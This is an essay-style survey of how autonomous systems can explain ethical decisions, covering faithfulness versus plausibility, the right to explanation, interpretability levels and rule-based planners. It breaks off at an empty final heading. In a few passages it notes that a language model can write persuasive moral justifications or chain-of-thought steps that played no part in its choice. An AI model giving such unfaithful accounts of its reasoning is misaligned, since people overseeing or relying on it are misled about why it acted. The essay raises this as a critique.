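# Explaining the ethical decisions of autonomous systems: interpretability, faithfulness and accuracy

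## What it means for a machine to explain an ethical decision

An explanation of a machine's ethical decision tells a person why an automated system chose or recommended one option over another in a matter that affects someone's welfare, rights or fair treatment. Most ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence ask for something like this under the heading of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft technical standard on transparency, cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of guidelines included transparency, more than included any other principle. The paper also notes that the guidelines define the word differently and vaguely.

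Explaining an ethical decision is difficult partly because "a good explanation" can mean several things, and one can be present without the others. A patient may understand a reason that the system never used. An engineer may have an exact record of the computation that no patient could understand. A hospital that insists on a system simple enough to explain may end up with worse decisions, though whether it does is an empirical question.

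### Which systems

A decision counts as ethical here because of its effect on people, whether or not the system represents any moral rule. This definition includes rule-based robots, such as those that Dennis and Fisher (2018) survey in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. One program vetoes an autonomous weapon's attack if the attack would break a coded prohibition, and another ranks an unmanned aircraft's flight plans by the principles each plan would violate.

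It also covers scoring and allocation models, which turn facts about a person into a number or a ranking. In a dispute that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more borderline case, a system that predicts how much longer each intensive-care patient will need to stay but leaves the clinician to decide who moves to another ward when beds run out. Finally, it covers language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. People now use them for advice on moral problems and as agents that act on their behalf.

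These systems differ a good deal in how much ethics they contain. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gave the classification that most of the field still uses:

- An ethical impact agent merely has ethical consequences. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or security considerations in its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
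- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information across a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, where the cash machine only acts according to it.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

For explanation, the important distinction is between explicit agents and systems that merely have ethical effects. An explicit agent contains a principle that it can cite, and Dennis and Fisher read Moor's category as including the ability to justify its choices. A credit-scoring formula contains no such principle, so while someone can explain how it produced a score, any moral defence of the score has to come from the people who built the formula or use it.

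The line between implicit and explicit agents is not always sharp, though. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the argument, Moor (2007) allowed that the two may sometimes differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles. Language models make this allowance awkward because they write out moral principles on request, but those principles may or may not influence the answers they give.

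Moor also suggested judging a robot's ethical competence by asking it for justifications and seeing whether they are as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker. He considered this the most credible test because people often disagree about the right answer. It seems too weak for a system that has learned from human writing, because such a system can produce a persuasive justification that played no part in its choice. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, which Moor's test fails to do. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, moral performance means producing appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

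Even a machine that behaves well needs to be explainable. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a hospital robot that looks after three patients on one battery. It has enough charge to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to reach the charging station afterwards. If more emergencies are likely later, a robot that maximised expected benefit could leave without treating the patient. Baum and colleagues think designers should rule this out with explicit constraints, a task they assign to machine ethics. They treat explainability as a separate task, and argue that people would not be justified in trusting even a robot that behaved as well as possible if they could not understand its reasons.

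### The basic terms

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its computation without a second model to explain it. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) adopts an existing distinction between two senses of interpretability. A model is decomposable if a person can understand each of its parts, and simulatable if a person can grasp it as a whole. A points system with three entries is both, while one with three hundred entries might be decomposable but not simulatable.

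A model is opaque if it is too large, too complex or too secret for a person to follow. The intensive-care system is opaque because it is complex. It is a deep neural network, a program that computes its output from a very large number of learned numerical weights. Even a simple formula can be opaque if a company keeps it as a trade secret.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method after an opaque model has produced its output. For the intensive-care network, Hummel and colleagues show clinicians a heat map of the five measurements that most influenced a patient's predicted stay, coloured by whether each lengthened or shortened it. The map comes from a second computation, and it could be wrong about what influenced the prediction.

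An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the standard statement of this difference, illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a reason for it. If the judge believes the reason reflects how the model works, a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that people cannot certify faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

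Two of their cautions apply to almost everything written on the subject since. The first is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs, and users have to judge whether it is faithful enough for their purpose. The second is that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" need to be checked. Researchers once made this claim about attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words more than others, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights show why the model produced its output.

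Checking an explanation is hard because nobody can observe an opaque model's reasoning directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

Accuracy is how often a system's output matches its target, such as a medical outcome or a human judgement. For ethical decisions, someone has to choose that target. *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning in language models, observes that moral dilemmas, unlike many mathematics and programming problems, allow several defensible conclusions. A model can therefore be highly accurate at predicting what most people would choose and still be wrong according to someone who thinks most people are mistaken.

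Justification refers to the norms or values that make a decision acceptable, as distinct from the causes that produced it. The two can coincide, as when a robot refuses an order because of a good rule, but often they do not. Philosophers disagree about whether a person is owed the real cause or only a sound justification.

### One kidney, two patients

An invented rule for deciding which of two patients gets a kidney illustrates these terms. A patient gets 1 point for having the higher expected gain in life-years, 1 point for having dependents, and 1 point for having waited more than 6 years. The patient with more points gets the kidney.

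The gain in life-years is how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people's judgements about kidney patients, gave its participants the example of someone who would live 7 years without a transplant and 15 with one, a gain of 8. The form of the rule is also plausible. When Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed lay people about such choices for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some of the interviewees also used points and thresholds.

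| | Patient A | Patient B | Points (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in life-years | 12 | 10 | 1–0 |
| Dependents | none | 2 | 0–1 |
| Years waiting | 7 | 3 | 1–0 |
| Total | | | 2–1 |

A gets the kidney. Suppose the hospital tells B, "A has waited longer than you." This explanation is plausible because it is true, B can check it, and it appeals to a familiar idea of fairness. But it is unfaithful, because the rule compares each patient's wait with six years, not with the other patient's wait.

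The difference shows once the facts change. Had A waited 5 years, A would still have waited longer than B, so anyone who believed the explanation would expect A to win. Under the rule A loses a point and the result is a 1–1 tie. Other changes separate the two as well:

| Change to the facts | Points (A–B) | Result under the rule | Result expected from "A has waited longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–1 | A | A |
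| A has waited 5 years | 1–1 | tie | A |
| B has waited 6½ years | 2–2 | tie | A |
| A would gain only 9 life-years | 1–2 | B | A |
| B has no dependents | 2–0 | A | A |

"Whoever has waited longer wins" gives the right result in two of the five rows. Surrogate fidelity is the share of cases in which a simple stand-in gives the same output as the system it explains. The two-in-five figure means little here because the rows were picked to expose the error. With a different selection, the stand-in could have matched the system in every row and still misdescribed the rule.

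A faithful answer to B would be "A got a point for a larger expected gain and a point for waiting more than six years, and you got a point for having dependents." This is a contrastive explanation, one that answers "why this rather than that?" B can work out from it that three and a half more years of waiting would have brought B level with A, and that an expected gain above 12 years would have won B the kidney. An intermediate answer, "A would gain more and has waited longer", names the two factors that counted for A but misdescribes the second, since A got the point for waiting more than six years, not for waiting longer than B. Faithfulness comes in degrees in roughly this sense.

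Even after a faithful answer, B can still object by asking why having children should count at all, and why the line falls at six years rather than five. B is then asking for a justification, which the points cannot provide.

### Who asks, and what they need

B is only one of the people who might want an explanation of this decision.

- The person affected usually wants to know whether to contest the result, or how to change it. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists recourse and contestation as this group's needs. In the credit case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, under the procedure "actually applied". It added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result, which is the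 kind of information in the second kidney table. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. Practice may lag well behind this. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people with little technical knowledge need to know about algorithmic systems that could affect them, starts from the view that current explanations rarely meet such people's needs.
- The operator has to decide whether to rely on the output this time. The dangerous case for the intensive-care clinician is a very sick patient for whom the system wrongly predicts a short stay, and a useful explanation helps the clinician notice. For someone living with a care robot, Winfield and colleagues suggest answers to questions like "what would you do if I fell down?"
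- The developer wants to find faults and improve performance, and can use technical detail that would defeat anyone else on this list.
- The auditor or safety certifier needs evidence about the system in general: how the maker tested it, and at more demanding levels the source code and the origin of the training data. An accident investigator needs something narrower, a record of the events and ideally of the system's internal decision-making just before things went wrong.
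- A court, with the lawyers and expert witnesses who appear in it, has to interpret what investigators found and may also look at how carefully the company managed quality and risk. Where a company pleads trade secrecy, the European ruling requires it to show the protected information to the court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that these needs can conflict, since regulators and auditors look for formality and accountability while end users want simplicity. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft standard that tries to combine these demands in one definition, which requires transparent information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the decision, and in a form meaningful to the person who receives it. Under this definition, a hospital may tell B less than it tells an auditor, but "A has waited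 longer" still fails, however well B understands it.

### Three separate questions

Finding out whether people understand an explanation requires studying them. A researcher could give B the faithful explanation and ask B what would have happened if A had waited 5 years. B's satisfaction with the explanation would be weaker evidence of understanding, because people can be satisfied with a reason they have misunderstood.

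Evidence about whether an explanation is true of a system has to come from the system itself, for instance from changing the inputs and watching the output. How well people do with an explanation does not show that it is true, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. Suppose a tool claims to highlight the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model works.

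The three-point rule is easy to explain partly because it ignores the size of each difference, which may make its decisions worse. A lead of one life-year earns the same point as a lead of ten. Suppose one patient would gain 10 life-years, has no dependents and has waited 3 years, while another would gain 3 life-years, has a child and has waited 7 years. The rule picks the second patient by 2 points to 1 and gives up 7 life-years. If the goal is to save as many life-years as possible, that is an error, and a more complicated model might avoid it. Someone who thinks that long waits and dependent children should count may see no error.

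## Arguments over whether the explanation must show the real cause

The hospital that gave the kidney to A could offer B the reason the system actually put A first, or a good reason for putting A first. It can offer both if the system uses a short points rule, but may be able to offer only the second if the system is a large neural network. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether B would then have grounds for complaint.

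### The case for the real cause

The argument that B would have a complaint runs roughly as follows:

1. People should be able to contest the decisions that others make about them, get mistakes corrected, and give or withhold informed consent.
2. They can do these things only if they know what produced the decision.
3. A plausible but false reason does not give them this knowledge, and it can leave them worse off than no reason at all.

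The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a version of the first premise. She calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding officials accountable when they misapply them. Her claim covers only hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. One of her examples is a proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its schoolteachers. The city fired teachers partly because of their ratings, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain the results.

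Consent is hard to apply to this account because people cannot refuse institutions they cannot avoid. The closest thing in Vredenburgh's version is an informed say over the rules. Consent matters more directly in medicine. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites Chan's argument that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment to respect a patient's autonomy. If a patient accepts an operation because of a reason that played no part in the recommendation, they have agreed on false grounds.

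To support the second premise, Buijsman points out that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still reject the reasoning. B might agree that A has waited seven years but deny that this should matter. To argue against giving weight to the wait, B has to know that it affected the decision, and B can't learn this from the input data or the system's accuracy score. Developers need similar information to correct the system. Speith (2024) notes in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* that explanations can help them find which part of a machine's moral reasoning is defective.

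Vredenburgh's own example of correction is an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments. It estimated each person's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal or irregular work received debt notices for money they did not owe. Campaigns publicised the method, and recipients could then get the mistakes corrected. Knowing the general method helped them do this, and they did not need an account of how the program had handled their particular case.

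Vredenburgh draws the same lesson, which makes her position more moderate than the three premises suggest. She thinks institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, but that accountability does not usually require the motives behind a particular decision. In her view, institutions also owe people general information about what causes good outcomes, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay, and free expert help in using all this information. Where a model is very complex, she would accept the rules of a simpler model whose outputs match the complex model's on new cases.

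She is firmer on the third premise. She argues that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people change their behaviour and do no better, or fail to hold anyone to account. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) illustrates this with a defendant who asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The defendant had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The defendant might now study for a diploma that makes no difference, and campaigners might waste time attacking the judge's reliance on diplomas. If everyone released that morning had also worn a blue T-shirt, the T-shirts would have fitted the data equally well. Babic and Cohen think that the most popular post hoc methods work like this clerk,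 because they find a simple pattern that fits the output and present it as the reason.

The clerk example also raises a difficulty for Vredenburgh, because a simplified rule can match a model on most cases and still be wrong about the one change that a particular applicant is considering. She accepts that some processes may allow only abstract and slightly inaccurate explanations, and her answer depends on the stakes. For high-stakes processes that distribute harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque systems that give people no chance to learn how to comply. She would tolerate more abstraction in those that distribute benefits, provided that applicants are equally well placed.

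Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, consider decisions whose criteria people have to discover as they go. They argue that requiring explanations that are both true and independently checkable would make such decisions less accurate, whether a human or an AI makes them. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right by itself, though legality, fairness or trust may still call for an explanation in particular cases. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, call a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that what people want from these explanations is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging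 the systems by their outcomes.

### Justification without explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) offer the most developed alternative in *Justifiability and AI*, arguing that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Two of the three wrote the parole example and still think that post hoc methods fail to reveal a model's reasons, but they have changed their view of what people need instead.

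The argument depends on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. Wanting a test result is his motivating reason. It explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

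Babic and colleagues then argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol because they rely on clinical trials and the regulators who assess them, even though scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding is not sufficient because a perfectly transparent system can be untrustworthy. For example, an organ-allocation rule might weigh all the right factors but also cut a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car, and anyone who understood this rule would trust it less.

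Babic and colleagues take the appeal court as their model for a better practice. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not usually try to find out what really moved the trial judge, who may not know either. They want people to assess algorithms in a similar way, by asking whether there is an acceptable ethical justification for how the benefits and harms are distributed. They think people have to do this moral reasoning, and are sceptical of automating it.

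One case from Babic and colleagues is a kidney queue of 100 patients. The first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. It is hard to see what could justify this order, and we can judge that without looking inside the model. Babic and colleagues consider one possible defence, that a fair lottery happened to produce the order, but they think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs.

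Tom's case is relatively easy because the outcome looks wrong. A harder case is a system that reaches defensible outcomes through a forbidden feature. Suppose the hospital's system always prefers patients from one ethnic group, and uses the three-point rule only to choose between patients of the same group. A belongs to the favoured group and B does not. A gets the kidney, and the points also favour A by 2 to 1, so the hospital can give B good normative reasons for the result by citing life-years and waiting time. But if A stood to gain only 9 life-years, the points would favour B by 2 to 1 and the system would still choose A.

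In 2023 Babic and Cohen used a similar example to argue against the view that justification is enough. A racist judge gives a Black defendant a longer sentence and cites lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a legitimate ground, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the discrimination shows only when the judge's sentences are compared across defendants.

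Babic and colleagues' 2026 account can partly deal with this, because it allows a justification to draw on the process as well as the outcomes. They say that society may want to exclude race from such decisions whatever the consequences, and they concede that an appeal court would care about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. But whether race entered a decision depends on what produced it, so someone who holds that race must not be used needs to know at least one causal fact about the system before calling its decision justified.

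However, that is much less than a full explanation. An auditor could change the ethnicity in A's and B's records, run the system again and see whether the result changes. The auditor would also have to check for stand-ins for ethnicity, such as an address. Statistics on outcomes may be enough in some cases, and Buijsman reports that the philosopher Maya Krishnan relies on them to argue that people can detect discrimination without an interpretable model. These statistics would work less well if the favoured group nearly always had more points, because the forbidden preference would then rarely change a result.

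Justifications are also little help to people deciding what to do next. Babic and Cohen (2023) give the example of two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The front pilot might slow down for several good reasons, such as thick cloud or too large a gap between the aircraft. The pilot behind needs to know the actual reason, because a wrong belief about it could cause a crash the next time the cloud thickens. B similarly needs to know the actual reason when deciding whether waiting three more years would help. Babic and colleagues now say that a justification can show respect for someone even if it gives them no practical way to change the result. This seems right, but it abandons one of the main things Vredenburgh wanted explanations to do.

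They also admit that decision-makers can give false justifications, but they argue that a stated reason at least gives others something to scrutinise. If a hospital says that it treated the sickest flu patients first, people can check whether it did, and whether its measure of sickness missed more Black patients than White ones. Experiments can test how much justifications affect the trust of the people who receive them.

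### Reliability in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanation on different grounds. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that in such a field people should choose a diagnostic system by its tested accuracy, because a less accurate system leaves some diseases undiagnosed and sends some patients for unnecessary tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless those models bring other benefits that make up for these harms.

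Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis improves patients' health only if clinicians use it well, and clinicians may ignore a system they cannot understand. If enough of them do, a less accurate but interpretable system could save more lives. Designers would then have a reason to build interpretable systems even if the clinicians' preference for them were mere prejudice.

Buijsman supports the same point with experiments on how people use AI advice. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from an 86% accurate system, largely because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when it differed from the system's. In another, by Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently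 because they put in less effort when the advice was better.

These results count against using a system's accuracy as a measure of how good the outcomes will be. They do not show that explanations would help, and Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation led to little or no improvement in most studies. He also grants that if an opaque system still produced better final outcomes, that would be a reason to favor London's side. He proposes requiring an explanation of the decision, not of the system. For instance, an opaque program could support a human decision-maker, as long as the human could give reasons for the final choice without citing the program's output.

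London's argument seems strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as success. A trial can establish that aspirin relieves pain, and follow-up can establish whether a tumour was malignant. No comparable test can establish whether A or B should have had the kidney, because people disagree about how to weigh life-years against waiting time. Proven reliability could therefore support using an opaque model to predict how long A will live with a transplant, but it could not settle how much that prediction should count. London also assumes that interpretable models are less accurate, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others dispute.

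### The double standard

A related objection is that critics of opaque systems hold machines to a higher standard than people. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent rationalisations afterwards. Moral judgement may be especially prone to this. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist theory, as summarised by Vijayaraghavan and Badea, people make quick emotional judgements and then construct moral reasons for them. If a transplant committee's reasons may be rationalisations, it seems unfair to reject a machine because its reasons may be rationalisations too.

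Hatherley and colleagues find this argument persuasive against a total ban on opaque systems. But they point out that an interpretable system could still be better than either an opaque machine or an opaque human colleague.

Babic and Cohen's 2023 reply goes further, arguing that courts tolerate a gap between a judge's real and stated reasons because judges often cannot know their real ones, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If judges could report their real reasons, appeals would work much better. Developers can report the real reasons behind an interpretable algorithm's output, at least in the sense that they can state exactly which inputs led to it, so Babic and Cohen conclude that society should expect them to. Developers cannot do the same for a large neural network, so there the demand amounts to replacing the network with a simpler model, which Babic and Cohen accept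 sometimes reduces accuracy. They tentatively favour banning opaque models only in some settings where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake.

Vredenburgh largely avoids the charge of a double standard because the right to explanation she defends also applies to human bureaucracies. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because she expects algorithmic explanations to be easier to produce. That reason depends on the easily produced explanations being true, which Babic and Cohen deny.

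### Minimum levels for different agents

Most of these writers end up asking for different amounts of explanation in different settings. Vijayaraghavan and Badea try to turn this idea into a scheme. They arrange interpretability into four levels, ordered loosely by how difficult it is to build an agent that reaches them:

- a black box, with no explanation
- a black box with post hoc explanations
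- algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the agent learns, which in practice they treat as rules or probabilistic limits on its behaviour
- decomposability, which for moral decisions means an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision

They then recommend a minimum for each type of agent. The types overlap, so one agent may have to meet several of these requirements.

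| Type of agent | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box in a narrow, well-defined task | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important subgroups of people |
| Single-purpose agent | Guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose agent | The same guarantees, plus step-by-step explanations for particular tasks |
| Many agents acting together | Guarantees for each agent, combined into limits on the whole group |
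| Agent with several kinds of stakeholder | Explanations suited to each kind, in both algorithmic and textual form |

They also advise against agents that learn morality only from data, and prefer those that start from a moral framework or combine the two.

The scheme rests mainly on what Vijayaraghavan and Badea call the Artus-Badea law, which holds that an agent gains causal power as it grows in scale, and so carries more risk. Their example is a program that sorts the news to show cheerful stories first. It hardly needs explaining while one person uses it, but if millions use it, it may contribute to dividing them into groups that never see the same news. The "law" is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not determine where any of the minimums should be set. Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe their proposals as general safety rules based on limited evidence, and expect them to change.

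A more serious problem is that the levels rank agents by how hard they are to build, not by how faithful their explanations are. A black box with post hoc explanations ranks above one with none, but Babic and Cohen argue that giving the blue T-shirt as a reason for denying parole would do more harm than giving no reason. The same problem affects the top level when the agent is a language model. Vijayaraghavan and Badea suggest that chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, could provide step-by-step explanations. But a model could qualify for the top level by writing persuasive steps unrelated to its choice, just as it could pass Moor's test of moral competence.

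## Explanations derived from explicit ethical rules

Some systems make decisions using explicit moral rules and compute their explanations from the same rules, whereas a language model's written reasons may be unrelated to its choice. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes one such rule-based system, a robot planner.

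### How the planner finds its reasons

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. This planner represents the world as a list of facts that are either true or false, such as whether a certain person will die. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The designer also gives every action and fact a number for its moral value, which is negative if it is bad, zero if neutral and positive if good. The designer can value an action independently of its effects, for example by rating it neutral even though all its effects are bad, because some ethical theories judge actions apart from their results.

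The planner can test a plan against three principles, all much simpler than the theories philosophers defend under the same names:

- Deontology permits a plan if it contains no bad action.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if the robot could not have reached a final state with a higher total value.
- Do-no-harm permits a plan if its actions bring about none of the bad facts that hold at the end.

Each principle becomes a logical formula about the plan, and the plan is permissible if the formula is true. Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with a plan of three actions, where a₁ is good and a₂ and a₃ are bad. Under deontology the formula is "a₁ is not bad, and a₂ is not bad, and a₃ is not bad". The program then works as follows:

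1. It evaluates the formula, which is false, so the plan is impermissible.
2. It lists the smallest sets of statements that would make the formula false. There are three, each with one member: "a₁ is bad", "a₂ is bad" and "a₃ is bad".
3. It discards "a₁ is bad", which is not true of this plan. The two that remain are the sufficient reasons, and each is enough to forbid the plan.
4. It looks for the smallest set that includes something from every sufficient reason. This is "a₂ is bad" together with "a₃ is bad", which Krarup and colleagues call the necessary reasons.

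The distinction matters to anyone who wants to repair the plan. The plan is forbidden because a₂ is bad, but removing only a₂ would leave it forbidden, because the other action is also bad. Neither action's badness is therefore a necessary reason by itself. The necessary reasons show that both actions must be removed.

Lindner and Möllney (2019) developed the method for single actions in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*. Their sufficient reasons are prime implicants of the formula (minimal conditions that guarantee it), and their necessary reasons are prime implicates (minimal conditions that follow from it). They also look for a reason that is a necessary part of a sufficient one, because it gives a short answer. If pulling a lever kills one person, the full sufficient reason against pulling it is that the death is bad and that pulling causes it.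 Both parts are necessary, so the program can answer that pulling causes the death. But if pulling kills two people, either death would be enough to forbid pulling the lever, so no short answer of this kind exists and the program has to use one of the longer forms.

### The trolley case

In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Krarup and colleagues model this with three statements that can be true or false: the five will die, the one will die, and the decision is over. At the start, only the first is true. Refraining ends the decision and changes nothing else, while pulling the lever also saves the five and causes the one to die. The model assigns −5 to the deaths of the five and 5 to their survival, −1 to the death of the one and 1 to that person's survival, and 0 to everything else,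 including both actions.

| | Refrain | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Result | five die, one lives | five live, one dies |
| Value of the final state | −5 + 1 = −4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Deontology | permissible | permissible |
| Utilitarianism | impermissible | permissible |
| Do-no-harm | permissible | impermissible |

Do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever because doing so would cause the one person's death. It permits refraining because the five were already going to die, so their deaths are not an effect of doing nothing. This reasoning does not depend on how many people are on each track, so do-no-harm would still forbid pulling the lever if five hundred people were on the main track.

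Suppose the planner runs under do-no-harm and recommends refraining, and the conductor asks why it refrained rather than pulled. The program turns this contrastive question into a new planning problem, in which the plan must include pulling and still satisfy do-no-harm. No such plan exists, so the program drops do-no-harm and finds the plan of pulling. It then computes the necessary reasons for each plan and compares them. Refraining is permissible because it does not cause the deaths of the five, whereas pulling is impermissible because it causes the death of the one.

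The conductor is not satisfied and asks the same question under utilitarianism. The answer in Krarup and colleagues' example is that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, for the reason already given, and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees and pulls the lever. Both halves are accurate, but they apply different principles, so the comparison is weak. The answer also omits that utilitarianism forbids refraining. The conductor makes the decisive choice between the two principles, and no formula in the planner supplies a reason for it.

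A similar gap arises whenever one principle permits several plans. Deontology permits both pulling and refraining, so the formula can explain why either plan was permissible, but not why the planner chose the one it did.

### Comparing a choice with its alternatives

An agent that ranks whole courses of action can close some of this gap. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, give the example of a robot shopping for someone who wants glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them but could walk out without paying. It has two rules, written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. It must never leave the shop with something it has not bought, and it must leave with as many things as possible. The rule against stealing takes priority, and no amount of success with the other rule can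 make up for breaking it. The robot counts one violation per item and picks the course of action with the least serious violations, which is to buy the glasses and leave.

If the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the program works out a course of action in which the robot picks up both items, pays for the watch, and walks out. It then compares the rule violations in the two courses. The actual course broke the weaker rule once, over the watch, while the alternative would have broken the stronger rule once, over the unpaid glasses. The robot replies that it could have left with everything but would have broken more important rules, which it can name on request.

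If the user asks the robot why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. This is the right answer because the choice between the glasses and the watch was arbitrary. A system built only to sound plausible would probably have given a reason for choosing the glasses.

Even with explicit rules, an explanation can misrepresent the decision. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best course, so the program never considers whether the alternative was better. If the agent had made a mistake, its explanation could not reveal it. Translation into English also makes the explanation somewhat less faithful. The robot states its second rule as "I must leave the store while holding everything", although the rule only adds a penalty for each missing item. Kasenberg and colleagues knew of a more exact wording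 but thought it would make the sentences needlessly complex.

The shopping robot knows exactly what each action will do. Baum and colleagues wanted their hospital robot to cope with uncertainty. Its patients can call for help, but the robot does not learn how urgent a request is until it arrives, since patients might otherwise be tempted to call everything urgent. All it has are probabilities. Baum and colleagues propose that it build a graph of arguments, an idea they take from formal argumentation theory, the study of how arguments for and against a conclusion combine:

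1. For every situation the robot might be in, and every principle that applies there, it constructs an argument for the options the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by the weight of the principle.
2. For each option, it adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments.
3. It adds the option's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary task, and chooses the option with the highest sum.

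An option with a moral strength of 18 and a usefulness of 3 would therefore beat one that scored 10 on both, by 21 to 20. The graph records everything that went into the decision, and Baum and colleagues regard the explanation as a by-product of it. But they leave open how to extract a useful explanation from the graph, which could be very large because it must include an argument for every combination of a possible situation and an applicable principle.

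The weighing also undermines the explicit constraints that Baum and colleagues wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the principle of answering urgent requests has a weight of 100, the principle of recharging before minor errands has a weight of 10, and both options are equally useful. If there is a 10% chance that the request is urgent, answering scores 10 and recharging 9. If the chance is 5%, answering scores 5 and recharging 9.5, so the robot goes to recharge and leaves a patient who may need resuscitating. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes strong guarantees nearly impossible, and they would want stricter limits on systems such as autonomous weapons. They claim that the hospital robot's behaviour would always be justifiable, even if nobody could verify that it was ethical.

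### What the proofs cover

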